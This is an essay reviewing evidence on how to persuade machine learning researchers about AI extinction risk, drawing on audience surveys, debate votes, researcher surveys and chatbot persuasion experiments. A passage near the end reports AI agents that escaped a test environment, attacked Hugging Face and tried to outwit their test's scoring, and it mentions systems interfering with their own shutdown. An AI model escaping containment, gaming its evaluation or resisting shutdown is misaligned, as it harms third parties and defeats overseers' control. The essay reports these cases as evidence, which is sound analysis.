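Kestin and Soares call the experts' result tentative but noteworthy. One interpretation they offer is that experts were better able to engage with the objections. The objection about language models, for example, might mean more to people who have thought hard about how AI systems work. If this is right, a knowledgeable audience would be giving the objections more weight than the replies, and an advocate who raised objections with such readers would be taking a real risk.

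But the downward movement consists of two people. If each was as likely to go up as down, both would go down one time in four, which is the paper's p-value of 0.25. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the paper tested the experts for a fall and every other group for a rise. A test for movement in either direction would give 0.5. The paper also reports that the data are four times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as under chance, but this ratio is always four when two people both move the same way, whatever the cause.

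An average fall of 4 points among ten people is a total of about 40 points, so the two probably each moved down one range. The survey had no question about their reasons. They might have changed their minds about language models, or one of them might have gone from 61% to 59% without remembering the first answer.

The other rows also don't fit the paper's interpretation well. If knowing the arguments makes people more responsive to objections, people who had read a great deal should have moved down more often than people who had read a moderate amount. Only one of 32 did, compared with three of 31. If the six people who moved down were spread at random over the 89, two or more of them would be experts about one time in seven.

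The experts' lack of upward movement is better evidence. None of the ten moved up, while 29 of the other 79 did, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The simplest explanation is that the experts already knew what Soares was going to say. The book had been out since 2025, and people who have read the arguments at expert level have usually settled on a number. This explanation predicts that most experts would stay put, as eight of the ten did. However, when the experts are compared only with people who had read a great deal, their lack of upward movement could easily be chance.

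People rated their familiarity after the event, so someone who found the talk full of surprises may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which alone would create some of the gradient. "Expert level" also refers to the arguments about existential risk, not to machine learning, so it could describe a philosopher who has followed the debate for years but not an engineer who trains language models and has never read about extinction risk. Familiarity had no significant relation to people's starting estimates, so the experts are unlikely to have been much more skeptical than everyone else before the event.

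### The Munk Debate vote

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates put the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" to a live audience. According to Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for it, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, so the audience couldn't settle the question by comparing the two sides' credentials.

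Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, and then came short rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion, and closing statements, according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds.

The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organizers asked the audience to vote later by email. An early count gave 61% for and 39% against. A commenter on von Wendt's post reported that the organizers had updated this to 64% and 36%. The official result on Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) is a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Some accounts put the swing at 4 points, probably because of rounding.

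A swing of this size is almost impossible to interpret because the second vote was held by email, and nobody outside the organization seems to know how many people replied. If nobody changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents replied, the second vote would come out at 64% to 36%. People on the side that had done unexpectedly well might easily have been a little keener to vote.

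The real swing could also have been larger. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the audience members visible behind the stage and found nearly a tie, and the moderator didn't seem to see a clear majority for either side. The few dozen people visible weren't a random sample, and there is no count of how they had voted at the start.

Munk Debates (2023) concluded that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote totals can't show this, because people may have switched in both directions. If 10% of each side had changed their minds, 6.7 points would have moved from supporting the motion to opposing it, and 3.3 points would have moved the other way. The final vote would still have been about 64% to 36%, even though a tenth of the audience had switched and the two teams had been equally persuasive.

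So a team that starts with two-thirds of the audience has more supporters to lose. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates in the American series Intelligence Squared, includes an example. In a debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the side in favor of the motion started with 57% of the vote, the side against it had 25%, and the rest were undecided. The side in favor won over 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, compared with 26% and 33% for the side against. Yet the vote in favor fell by one percentage point and the vote against rose by ten, so the side against won.

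In seven of those debates, the side in favor started with at least 60% and won only one. No such pattern appeared when the side against the motion started far ahead, so these seven are weak evidence of a general rule. The arithmetic still applies to the Munk Debate, so Bengio and Tegmark could have matched their opponents, or even done slightly better, and still lost.

A yes-or-no vote also hides most changes in P(doom). A listener whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% might reasonably have called AI an existential threat both times. At Harvard, 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. A survey that asked only whether the risk was at least 40% would have shown the share of people answering yes rise from 57% before the event to 65% afterwards.

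### A host and an opponent

The two formats would likely produce different results even with equally good speakers and identical audiences, so these two evenings don't show that advocates should answer questions but avoid debates.

Soares answered objections from the host, Kestin, who wasn't defending a rival conclusion and could move on after each reply. The audience heard one case, and its strength depended on how well Soares answered the objections. This is close to a spoken refutational message, so based on the meta-analyses, it should do slightly better than the same case without the objections. Most of the change in people's beliefs should come from the case itself, especially among those who hadn't heard it before. The Harvard results are consistent with this, but an effective one-sided talk could have produced them too.

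In a debate, the opponents choose which objections to raise, so they pick the most damaging ones, and they can respond to rebuttals. They also have reputations of their own and spend half the time arguing for the opposite conclusion. The audience therefore hears two competing cases, and the result depends on which is better. Two equally persuasive teams should leave an evenly divided audience where it was and pull a lopsided one toward the middle. A small loss for the side that started with 67% is about what we should expect if neither team was much better than the other.

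Answering objections can still help a debater. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analyzed 108 Intelligence Squared debates to see how each side used the other's ideas. They looked for words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. Winning sides took up more of these words than losing sides. To find out why, three people read a random sample of 50 of these words and judged 37 to be real points of discussion. The opposing side had taken up 26 of those to challenge them and 7 to agree.

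Zhang and colleagues used patterns of this kind to predict the winner about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study can't show whether contesting an opponent's points wins votes, because a team with good answers has more reason to bring those points up.

Some viewers of the Munk Debate thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed chances to do this. When Mitchell argued that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what we really want, for example, they could have replied that it would understand our goals and just not care about them, as a commenter on von Wendt's post suggested. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark, thought the audience had responded well to familiar reassurances, such as the idea that people have always been afraid of new technology. He thought advocates need to explain why these reassurances don't apply to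 AI.

Another commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved toward Bengio's position, because they already knew and agreed with what LeCun and Mitchell said, while some of what Bengio said was new. One comment proves very little, but it resembles the Harvard gradient, where the people who had heard least moved most. Perhaps people move toward whichever side tells them something they didn't know. For a skeptical machine learning researcher, that new information would be a reply she hasn't heard before.

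No AI risk debate from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published audience votes from before and after the debate. Shapira (2026), host of the show Doom Debates, defended the claim that AI will probably cause human extinction against a series of challengers at a Berkeley conference in June 2026. Challengers could attack any of three supporting claims: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. The audience voted only on when to replace one challenger with the next, so the votes measured how long people wanted to listen to an objection rather than whether they believed it.

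The Harvard format is closer to written argument, because an author also chooses which objections to raise and has the last word on each. But a researcher reading the piece may think of another objection, as an opponent would, and the author isn't there to answer it.

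## Which objections machine learning researchers raise

A writer who can't answer objections in person has to work out beforehand which ones her readers hold. For machine learning researchers, the best guide is Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, because he took its statements from AI researchers' responses to the case for AI risk.

### From interviews to nine statements

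In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, gave them the standard arguments that AI could be an existential risk, and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews and used Claude, a language model, to extract the main objections. He reworded the top nine as statements, reversing some so that agreeing meant being more worried.

The interviewees were reacting to the arguments themselves, which makes their objections a better starting point than an author's guesses. But the interviews began before ChatGPT came out, so they may not include objections that people thought of only after using it.

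Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2024, 111 of them (about 10%) responded. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agree, all respondents | Average, academics | Average, industry | Average, safety researchers |
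|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |

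The last two columns probably represent only 7 safety researchers and 14 industry respondents, since every safety researcher average is a multiple of 1/7 and every industry average is a multiple of 1/14.

None of the four objections in the top rows had majority support. An author who answers only the off-switch objection is answering a claim that about two-thirds of these respondents didn't endorse. The most widely shared doubt may be about whether existing methods can produce AGI (bottom row). Only 27% agreed that they can, though some of the others were neutral.

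Some people who hold an objection still take AI risk seriously. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, at least 19% agreed with both. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

Respondents who thought AIs would be tools without goals were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that we can turn the systems off. So readers who raise the off-switch objection also tend to doubt that an AI would want anything, which favors a reply about company revenue over one about self-preservation.

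Field's list also leaves out the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they reconstruct it, such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turning companies and politicians toward future problems. They reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more money could help with both present and future problems.

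A researcher could accept every technical claim in an AI risk essay and still make this complaint, because it concerns the essay's effects, not the truth of its conclusion. Some of Field's respondents came close to making it in their written answers. One thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another worried about slow harms such as fake news and inequality.

### Four texts and no clear shift

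Field also tested whether reading about AI risk changed these beliefs. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, and respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading it.

One text came from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, coauthor of a leading AI textbook. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned mostly about technologies other than AI. A third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The control, a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, didn't mention AGI or extinction.

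Only 87 people continued past the reading. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and the texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing.

The experiment could easily have missed a real difference. With about 22 readers per text, it could reliably detect only gaps of around three-quarters of a point or more between two texts on the five-point scale, assuming a correlation of about .7 between people's first and second answers. The average advantage of refutational messages over one-sided ones in the meta-analyses would be about 0.2 points on that scale. The 24 people who left could also have skewed the results. If a text annoyed some readers into quitting, the answers of those who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was.

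Russell's essay does answer objections. He wrote it in 2014 for an online discussion in which several contributors had dismissed worries about AI. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell uses this story to answer people who say that AGI is centuries away. He also says that the danger comes from machines that are good at pursuing badly chosen objectives, whether or not they are conscious or evil. Field used an excerpt, which he describes as a summary of alignment fears, so his readers may not have seen all of these replies.

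The high rating of Russell's text can't show that answering objections helped, because the text also had a famous author and a different argument from the others. Gates's interviewees preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers, which suggests another explanation for the rating. To test whether the replies to objections helped, Field would have needed a second version of Russell's text without them. Readers who found a text convincing didn't noticeably change their beliefs.

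### What the readers complained about

Field asked respondents what they found most implausible or problematic about the text they read, and published four of the answers. Two of them objected to extrapolating from trends. One compared the reasoning to that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which the respondent described as extending the trend in the number of transistors on a chip and expecting human-level intelligence when it matches the number of neurons in the brain. The other said that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be rich from the stock market, and that the same logic would eventually give us transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom.

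These are different objections. The complaint about transistors and neurons is that the graph measures the wrong thing, so even a trend that continues wouldn't tell us when AI reaches human ability. The Planck length example shows that a trend can't continue forever, but it doesn't show where the trend will stop. A reply to both might go like this:

> The length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish has been growing exponentially. This measures what the systems do, not how many transistors they use. The growth will stop at some point, and if it stops soon, we will have prepared for nothing. But nobody knows where the limit is, and it could be well above the level of a good researcher.

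A skeptic can still answer that finishing long software tasks isn't the same as having good research ideas. But the reply at least moves the disagreement from whether extrapolation is ever justified to what this trend measures.

Other research gives the complaint some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI and that their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. It also cites limited evidence that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they are asked. An author who relies on a predicted date should expect technical readers to know at least some of this.

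The shortest complaint was "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." There is no precedent for human extinction caused by AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, notes that the lack of historical base rates makes estimates for risks such as misalignment especially hard to calibrate. An author could admit this and offer evidence for individual steps of the argument, such as tests in which AI systems did something harmful to reach their assigned goal.

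The fourth respondent objected that the US was restricting AI while enemy nations were already pulling ahead. Better evidence that AI is dangerous would not answer this objection, because it is about policy.

### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. He asked how well respondents knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) and "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people). 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

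The safety researchers account for part of that gap. Since 23% of respondents knew the term that well, the 15% of them who agreed amount to only three or four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was too low. If all seven knew the term that well, slightly more than a fifth of the others who did agreed. That is still only about half of 41%, but the comparison then depends on fewer than 20 people.

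People who find the case for AI risk convincing have more reason to learn its vocabulary, so concern could also lead to familiarity with the terms. And people can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, though only 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could claim by the same reasoning that concern comes from not understanding the technology.

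Field's texts explaining the argument didn't measurably reduce skepticism, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main cause, though one short reading is a weak test. In the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, people who knew the arguments well weren't significantly more worried beforehand than anyone else.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides better evidence that informed people have objections. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including lab employees and academics who had published on self-improving AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI, faster each time and eventually without human help.

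Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 people did both. Limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

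One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. The student added that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which, and that machine learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. This argument may be wrong, but explaining instrumental convergence would not answer it.

The interviews also suggest that what researchers say about AI risk depends partly on where they work. A PhD student said that academics who raise an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some skeptics replied that the labs depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Both pressures may be real, but we can't use them to determine who is right.

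Field's explanation is probably true of some skeptics. An author who doesn't know whether her readers understand the basic ideas could define them in a sentence or two and spend most of her replies on the technical objections. Readers who already know the definitions would lose little time.

### Facts, forecasts and mechanisms

A reply that adds facts won't help much if both sides already accept them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyze what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They broke each argument into premises and paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. For the 7,526 pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other, they looked for the premises on which the two sides disagreed.

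A disagreement counted as a root if settling another one wouldn't make it disappear. About 40% of the roots concerned causes (how one thing would lead to another), 26% forecasts, 19% current facts, and 11% values. Current facts made up a larger share of the premises, about 39%.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear, as they have for earlier technologies, but Yampolskiy thinks this history is no guide when people can't try again after a failure.

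Two of the main optimistic arguments resemble statements in Field's survey. One is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and the other is that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. Finding similar objections in two such different sources makes it more likely that they are common.

Podcast guests are not typical researchers, though, and forecasts can be hard to separate from claims about causes. For example, "AI will improve gradually" is a forecast, but people usually believe it because of a view about what limits progress. The small share of objections about current facts matters more than the exact percentages.

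For an author, this means choosing evidence about how the harm would happen. An experiment in which a system interferes with its own shutdown to finish a harmless task would be relevant to the off-switch dispute. Most skeptics already know that some famous people are worried, so a list of them would add little.

### Which objections still hold in 2026

The newest large survey of AI researchers is only slightly more recent than Field's. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The 1,580 respondents in the analysis had all published at one of six leading venues, and about 10% of the people invited replied. The median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% the year before.

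Much of that jump may come from rounding, since people tend to choose numbers like 5 and 10, and a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Still, about half of the researchers gave at least 10%, so such estimates are harder to dismiss as a fringe view. A reader can call the risks "overstated" even so, if she is comparing these estimates with one of 95%.

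The claim that AGI is too far away has weakened the most. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By late 2024 the date was 2042. The forecast still depends on wording, since the date was 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll was small and used a less demanding definition of AGI than Field's survey, so comparing the two doesn't show whether opinion changed.

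Doubts about current methods have lasted better. In the same poll, 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought existing methods are enough. At least 18% must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it will arrive within five years or already exists, so an author can't assume that a reader who expects AGI soon thinks current methods are enough. One of Field's respondents argued more specifically that language models can't reason well enough to produce new knowledge. That objection is weaker now, because the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that AI systems are solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

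The off-switch objection, "We can always just turn off our AIs," depends on our noticing what they are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. The incident is much weaker evidence that an AI would resist being turned off, and a skeptic could fairly point out that OpenAI did step in once it knew.

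The incident also makes the claim that AIs are tools without goals less reassuring, though it doesn't refute it. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the outside investigation, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and outwit it. A skeptic can say they were pursuing the goal people had given them, not one of their own. But Hugging Face was attacked either way, so an author who uses this example doesn't have to argue about what the agents wanted.

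Skeptics of an intelligence explosion haven't had to concede much. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes systems that propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at further changes, but notes that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. But the subject has become more respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Barto and other prominent academics as co-authors, so a university researcher has less reason to fear looking like a crackpot for discussing it.

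Events may have strengthened one of these objections, the suspicion of hype. In the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and xAI said that we are now in the singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported these remarks but added that the industry had not achieved full self-improvement and that people still chose the research goals. A researcher who already distrusted the labs would notice that the leaders' claim went further than the progress reported, and an author who quotes those leaders as evidence of danger may fail to persuade her.

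## What makes a rebuttal work in conversations with chatbots

A good reply to a reader's objection usually states it fairly, shows some respect for the reader, and gives evidence against it. Older experiments on two-sided messages tested these parts together, so they can't show which part persuades people. Researchers can now test each part separately by having a chatbot hold hundreds of similar conversations with that part left out.

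In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories. They asked American adults online to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. GPT-4 condensed each answer into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The participant then had three rounds of conversation with a chatbot that had been given their explanation, and rated the same sentence again.

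The analysis included only people whose initial belief in the theory was 50 or above, and the average was about 82. The audience therefore began opposed to the chatbot's conclusion that the theory was false. Their reasons for believing the theory correspond to a skeptic's objections to AI risk.

### Removing one ingredient

In the baseline arm, the chatbot tried to change the participant's mind with arguments and evidence aimed at the reasons they had given. Each of the other arms in the table differed from the baseline in one way.

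| Arm | Change from the baseline | People | Average fall in belief, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| No facts | Chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| Facts without persuasive intent | Chatbot had to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Chatbot kept its replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
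| Openly persuasive | Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Debate | Participants knew they would be debating the chatbot | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |

Two further arms changed only how the researchers measured belief, and their results were close to the baseline's.

Only the no-facts arm differed credibly from the baseline. After adjusting for starting beliefs, its effect was 7.2 points smaller. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true difference is between 2.8 and 11.4 points (the 95% credible interval). In the no-facts arm, about 6% of people who started above 50 ended below it, compared with 17% in the baseline arm.

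The similar results in the other arms are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. The small average advantage of refutational messages in the meta-analyses converts to roughly 3 points on this scale, so the experiment could easily have missed an ingredient with an effect that size. In the openly persuasive arm, for example, the data are compatible with the warning having reduced the effect by about half.

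### Courtesy without evidence

The no-facts chatbot still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It mostly used analogies, stories and emotional appeals. It compared the Kennedy assassination theories to a game of telephone, and asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims and first responders.

The no-facts chatbot was also as courteous as the baseline chatbot. Costello and colleagues had another language model rate the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, grouped into five families. The no-facts messages scored about the same as the baseline on building rapport and finding common ground, but 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence. The chatbot that only had to inform scored 1.4 standard deviations lower than the baseline on rapport and about the same on evidence, and it changed beliefs just as much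 as the baseline did.

The same pattern appeared in a comparison of conversations across these arms. Each standard deviation increase in a message's use of facts and evidence was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts with a further 3.2-point fall. For rapport, the figure was −0.1, with an interval of −2.2 to 1.9. These results are correlational, and a chatbot may find better evidence when the theory is easier to refute, but the results agree with the randomized comparison.

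*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gave a different explanation for an earlier result from conversations without facts. It argued that chatbot conversations worked because the chatbot acknowledged people's arguments and then answered them with facts. The newer results support the role of facts much better than the role of acknowledgment.

An author can acknowledge an objection by being courteous about it, for example by saying that many thoughtful people share it, or by addressing what it claims. The experiment suggests that she can leave out much of the courtesy, but it doesn't show that she can ignore the claim. Even the chatbot that only had to inform was instructed to address the participant's claims in detail, and no arm tested a one-sided message, which would have given people good evidence while ignoring their reasons.

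The no-facts chatbot may also have failed partly because it changed the subject. Afterwards, 24% of its participants complained that it was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other arms, and 18% complained of too little evidence, compared with 7%. One participant wrote, "I wanted their sources." The machine learning researcher in Field's survey similarly complained that there was no evidence.

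Two replies to the off-switch objection show the difference. The first is in the style of the no-facts chatbot:

> It's natural to think we could just turn a dangerous system off, and many thoughtful researchers agree with you. But a team that has worked on something for years sometimes can't bring itself to stop, even when everyone senses that something is wrong.

The second is less friendly:

> People can turn off a system only if they know it is misbehaving. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

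Nobody has tested these two replies. If the conspiracy results carry over, the second should do better, even though it never compliments the reader. It also gives her something to check, and to dispute if she thinks the incident shows something else.

### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment by Costello and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2. One group read a single message from the chatbot, which had seen their reasons, and couldn't reply to it. This group is the most relevant to someone writing an essay. Another group had the full conversation, and a control group talked with the chatbot about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs.

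| Arm | People | Average fall in belief, in points (95% credible interval) | Went from above 50 to below it | Factual claims by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 336 | 14.6 (12.5 to 16.7) | 23% | 44 |
| Single message | 364 | 11.8 (9.7 to 13.8) | 17% | 19 |
| Unrelated conversation | 203 | 1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) | 1.5% | Not counted |

After subtracting the fall in the control group, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval of 58% to 101%. Of these arms, it is the closest to a written refutational message, and it worked well on people who disagreed with it. However, the chatbot wrote a new message for each person, which an essay's author can't do.

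*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that a chatbot's method of persuasion hardly matters. It reports two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 challenged each participant's position in one of four ways: a generic message, a message customized to the person, a six-turn conversation with direct arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the chatbot offered no new arguments and asked questions to help people find reasons in their own experience.

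Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with control groups that read or talked about board games. The customized message and the conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The motivational interview tended to do worst, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

The two papers don't contradict each other on customization. Costello and colleagues didn't test a generic message, so they can't say how much customization contributed. Argyle and colleagues did test one, but they customized their messages to people's demographics and political views, not to the reasons people gave for their position. A writer who knows only that someone is a 45-year-old Republican from Ohio can't tell which argument about immigration that person finds convincing.

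The topics and measures also differ. A conspiracy theory makes a factual claim, and a single fact can remove a reason for believing it. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave can learn that it had a rod along the top edge. How many immigrants a country should admit depends partly on values, which facts alone can't settle. Costello and colleagues asked how confident people were in one sentence about their own theory, while Argyle and colleagues averaged three questions about policy, so ten points on one scale can't be compared directly with three on the other.

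Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested chatbots on 707 British political issues with 76,977 participants. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static 200-word message. If the same were true of Argyle and colleagues' topics, the advantage would be about 1 to 2 percentage points. Their experiments could have missed it, because they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. Costello and colleagues' conversation was about 27% more effective than the single message, which also fits a modest advantage for conversation.

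Hackenburg and colleagues also came closer to testing whether it helps to know a person's reasons. One of their three personalization methods gave the chatbot the participant's own written explanation of their attitude. Across all three methods, personalization added only 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1. But people can state their reasons during a conversation, so the chatbot may have gained little from having them in advance. Knowing readers' reasons beforehand could help an essayist more, because she never hears them otherwise.

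### More claims or better ones

On political questions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a method based on listening was less persuasive than one based on information. Their most effective prompt, to provide facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than a prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which relies on sustained and respectful conversation, did worse than that basic prompt, as did reframing the issue in moral terms.

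They also found that each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern across its human and AI conditions, where the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Constraining the chatbot reduced its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

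The conspiracy experiments don't support fitting as many facts as possible into a rebuttal. The concise chatbot used half as many words as the baseline and made a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. The single message had 25 fewer claims than the conversation, and its effect was only about 3 points smaller. At 0.3 points per claim, the difference would have been 7 or 8 points, although the scales aren't the same. Perhaps the first few relevant facts produce most of the effect and later ones add little.

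A rebuttal that makes more claims can also be less accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Machine learning researchers are better able than the public to catch such errors, so an author writing for them would probably do better with two or three solid pieces of evidence on each objection than with a dozen unchecked ones.

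### From conspiracy theories to AI forecasts

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and the chatbot usually had far more information than they did about the theory they had chosen. Costello and colleagues suggest that this breadth of information is the chatbot's main advantage. An author writing about AI risk for machine learning researchers lacks this advantage, because many of her readers will know more than she does about how models are trained and where they fail.

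Education made no reliable difference. More educated people changed their views somewhat less after the conversation and somewhat more after the single message, but both differences could be due to chance. The number of counterarguments people had already heard didn't matter much either, which is encouraging for anyone addressing researchers who have already heard the case for AI risk.

People's opinions of those counterarguments may matter more. Relative to the control group, the conversation lowered belief by about 16 points among people less inclined to call the earlier counterarguments weak, and by about 9 points among those more inclined to. This difference was one of many comparisons and isn't statistically significant after correcting for that, but inoculation theory would lead us to expect the same of researchers who first heard weak arguments for AI risk.

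The larger problem is that many conspiracy theories are well-documented falsehoods, while the AI risk claim is a forecast on which experts disagree. Relative to the control group, the single message lowered belief by 10.3 points overall and by 12.4 points among people whose theory was false or mostly false. Assuming the arms had the same mix of theories, the effect was only 4 or 5 points among everyone else, whose theories included some that were arguably partly true and some too vague to judge. The gap between these two groups was smaller for the full conversation, so this result is only suggestive, but we should expect evidence to change fewer minds when it is less decisive.

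The objection that current methods won't produce human-level AI can't be refuted by a fact about the present the way the waving-flag claim is refuted by the rod. An author can still look for the part of an objection that evidence bears on, as in the reply about Hugging Face. But any answer to whether people would notice in time if a much more capable system misbehaved is still a forecast, and the author's evidence can only make one answer more likely.

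## Comparing the cases, and designing a clean test

The conspiracy experiments had no one-sided arm, and most of the AI cases have a similar gap.

| Case | Audience | Objections answered? | Random assignment to sidedness? | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army radio programs, 1945 | US soldiers | Only as a group | Yes, by platoon | Expected length of the war | No overall difference |
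| O'Keefe's refutational average | 42 studies | Yes | Generally | Persuasion | r = .08 |
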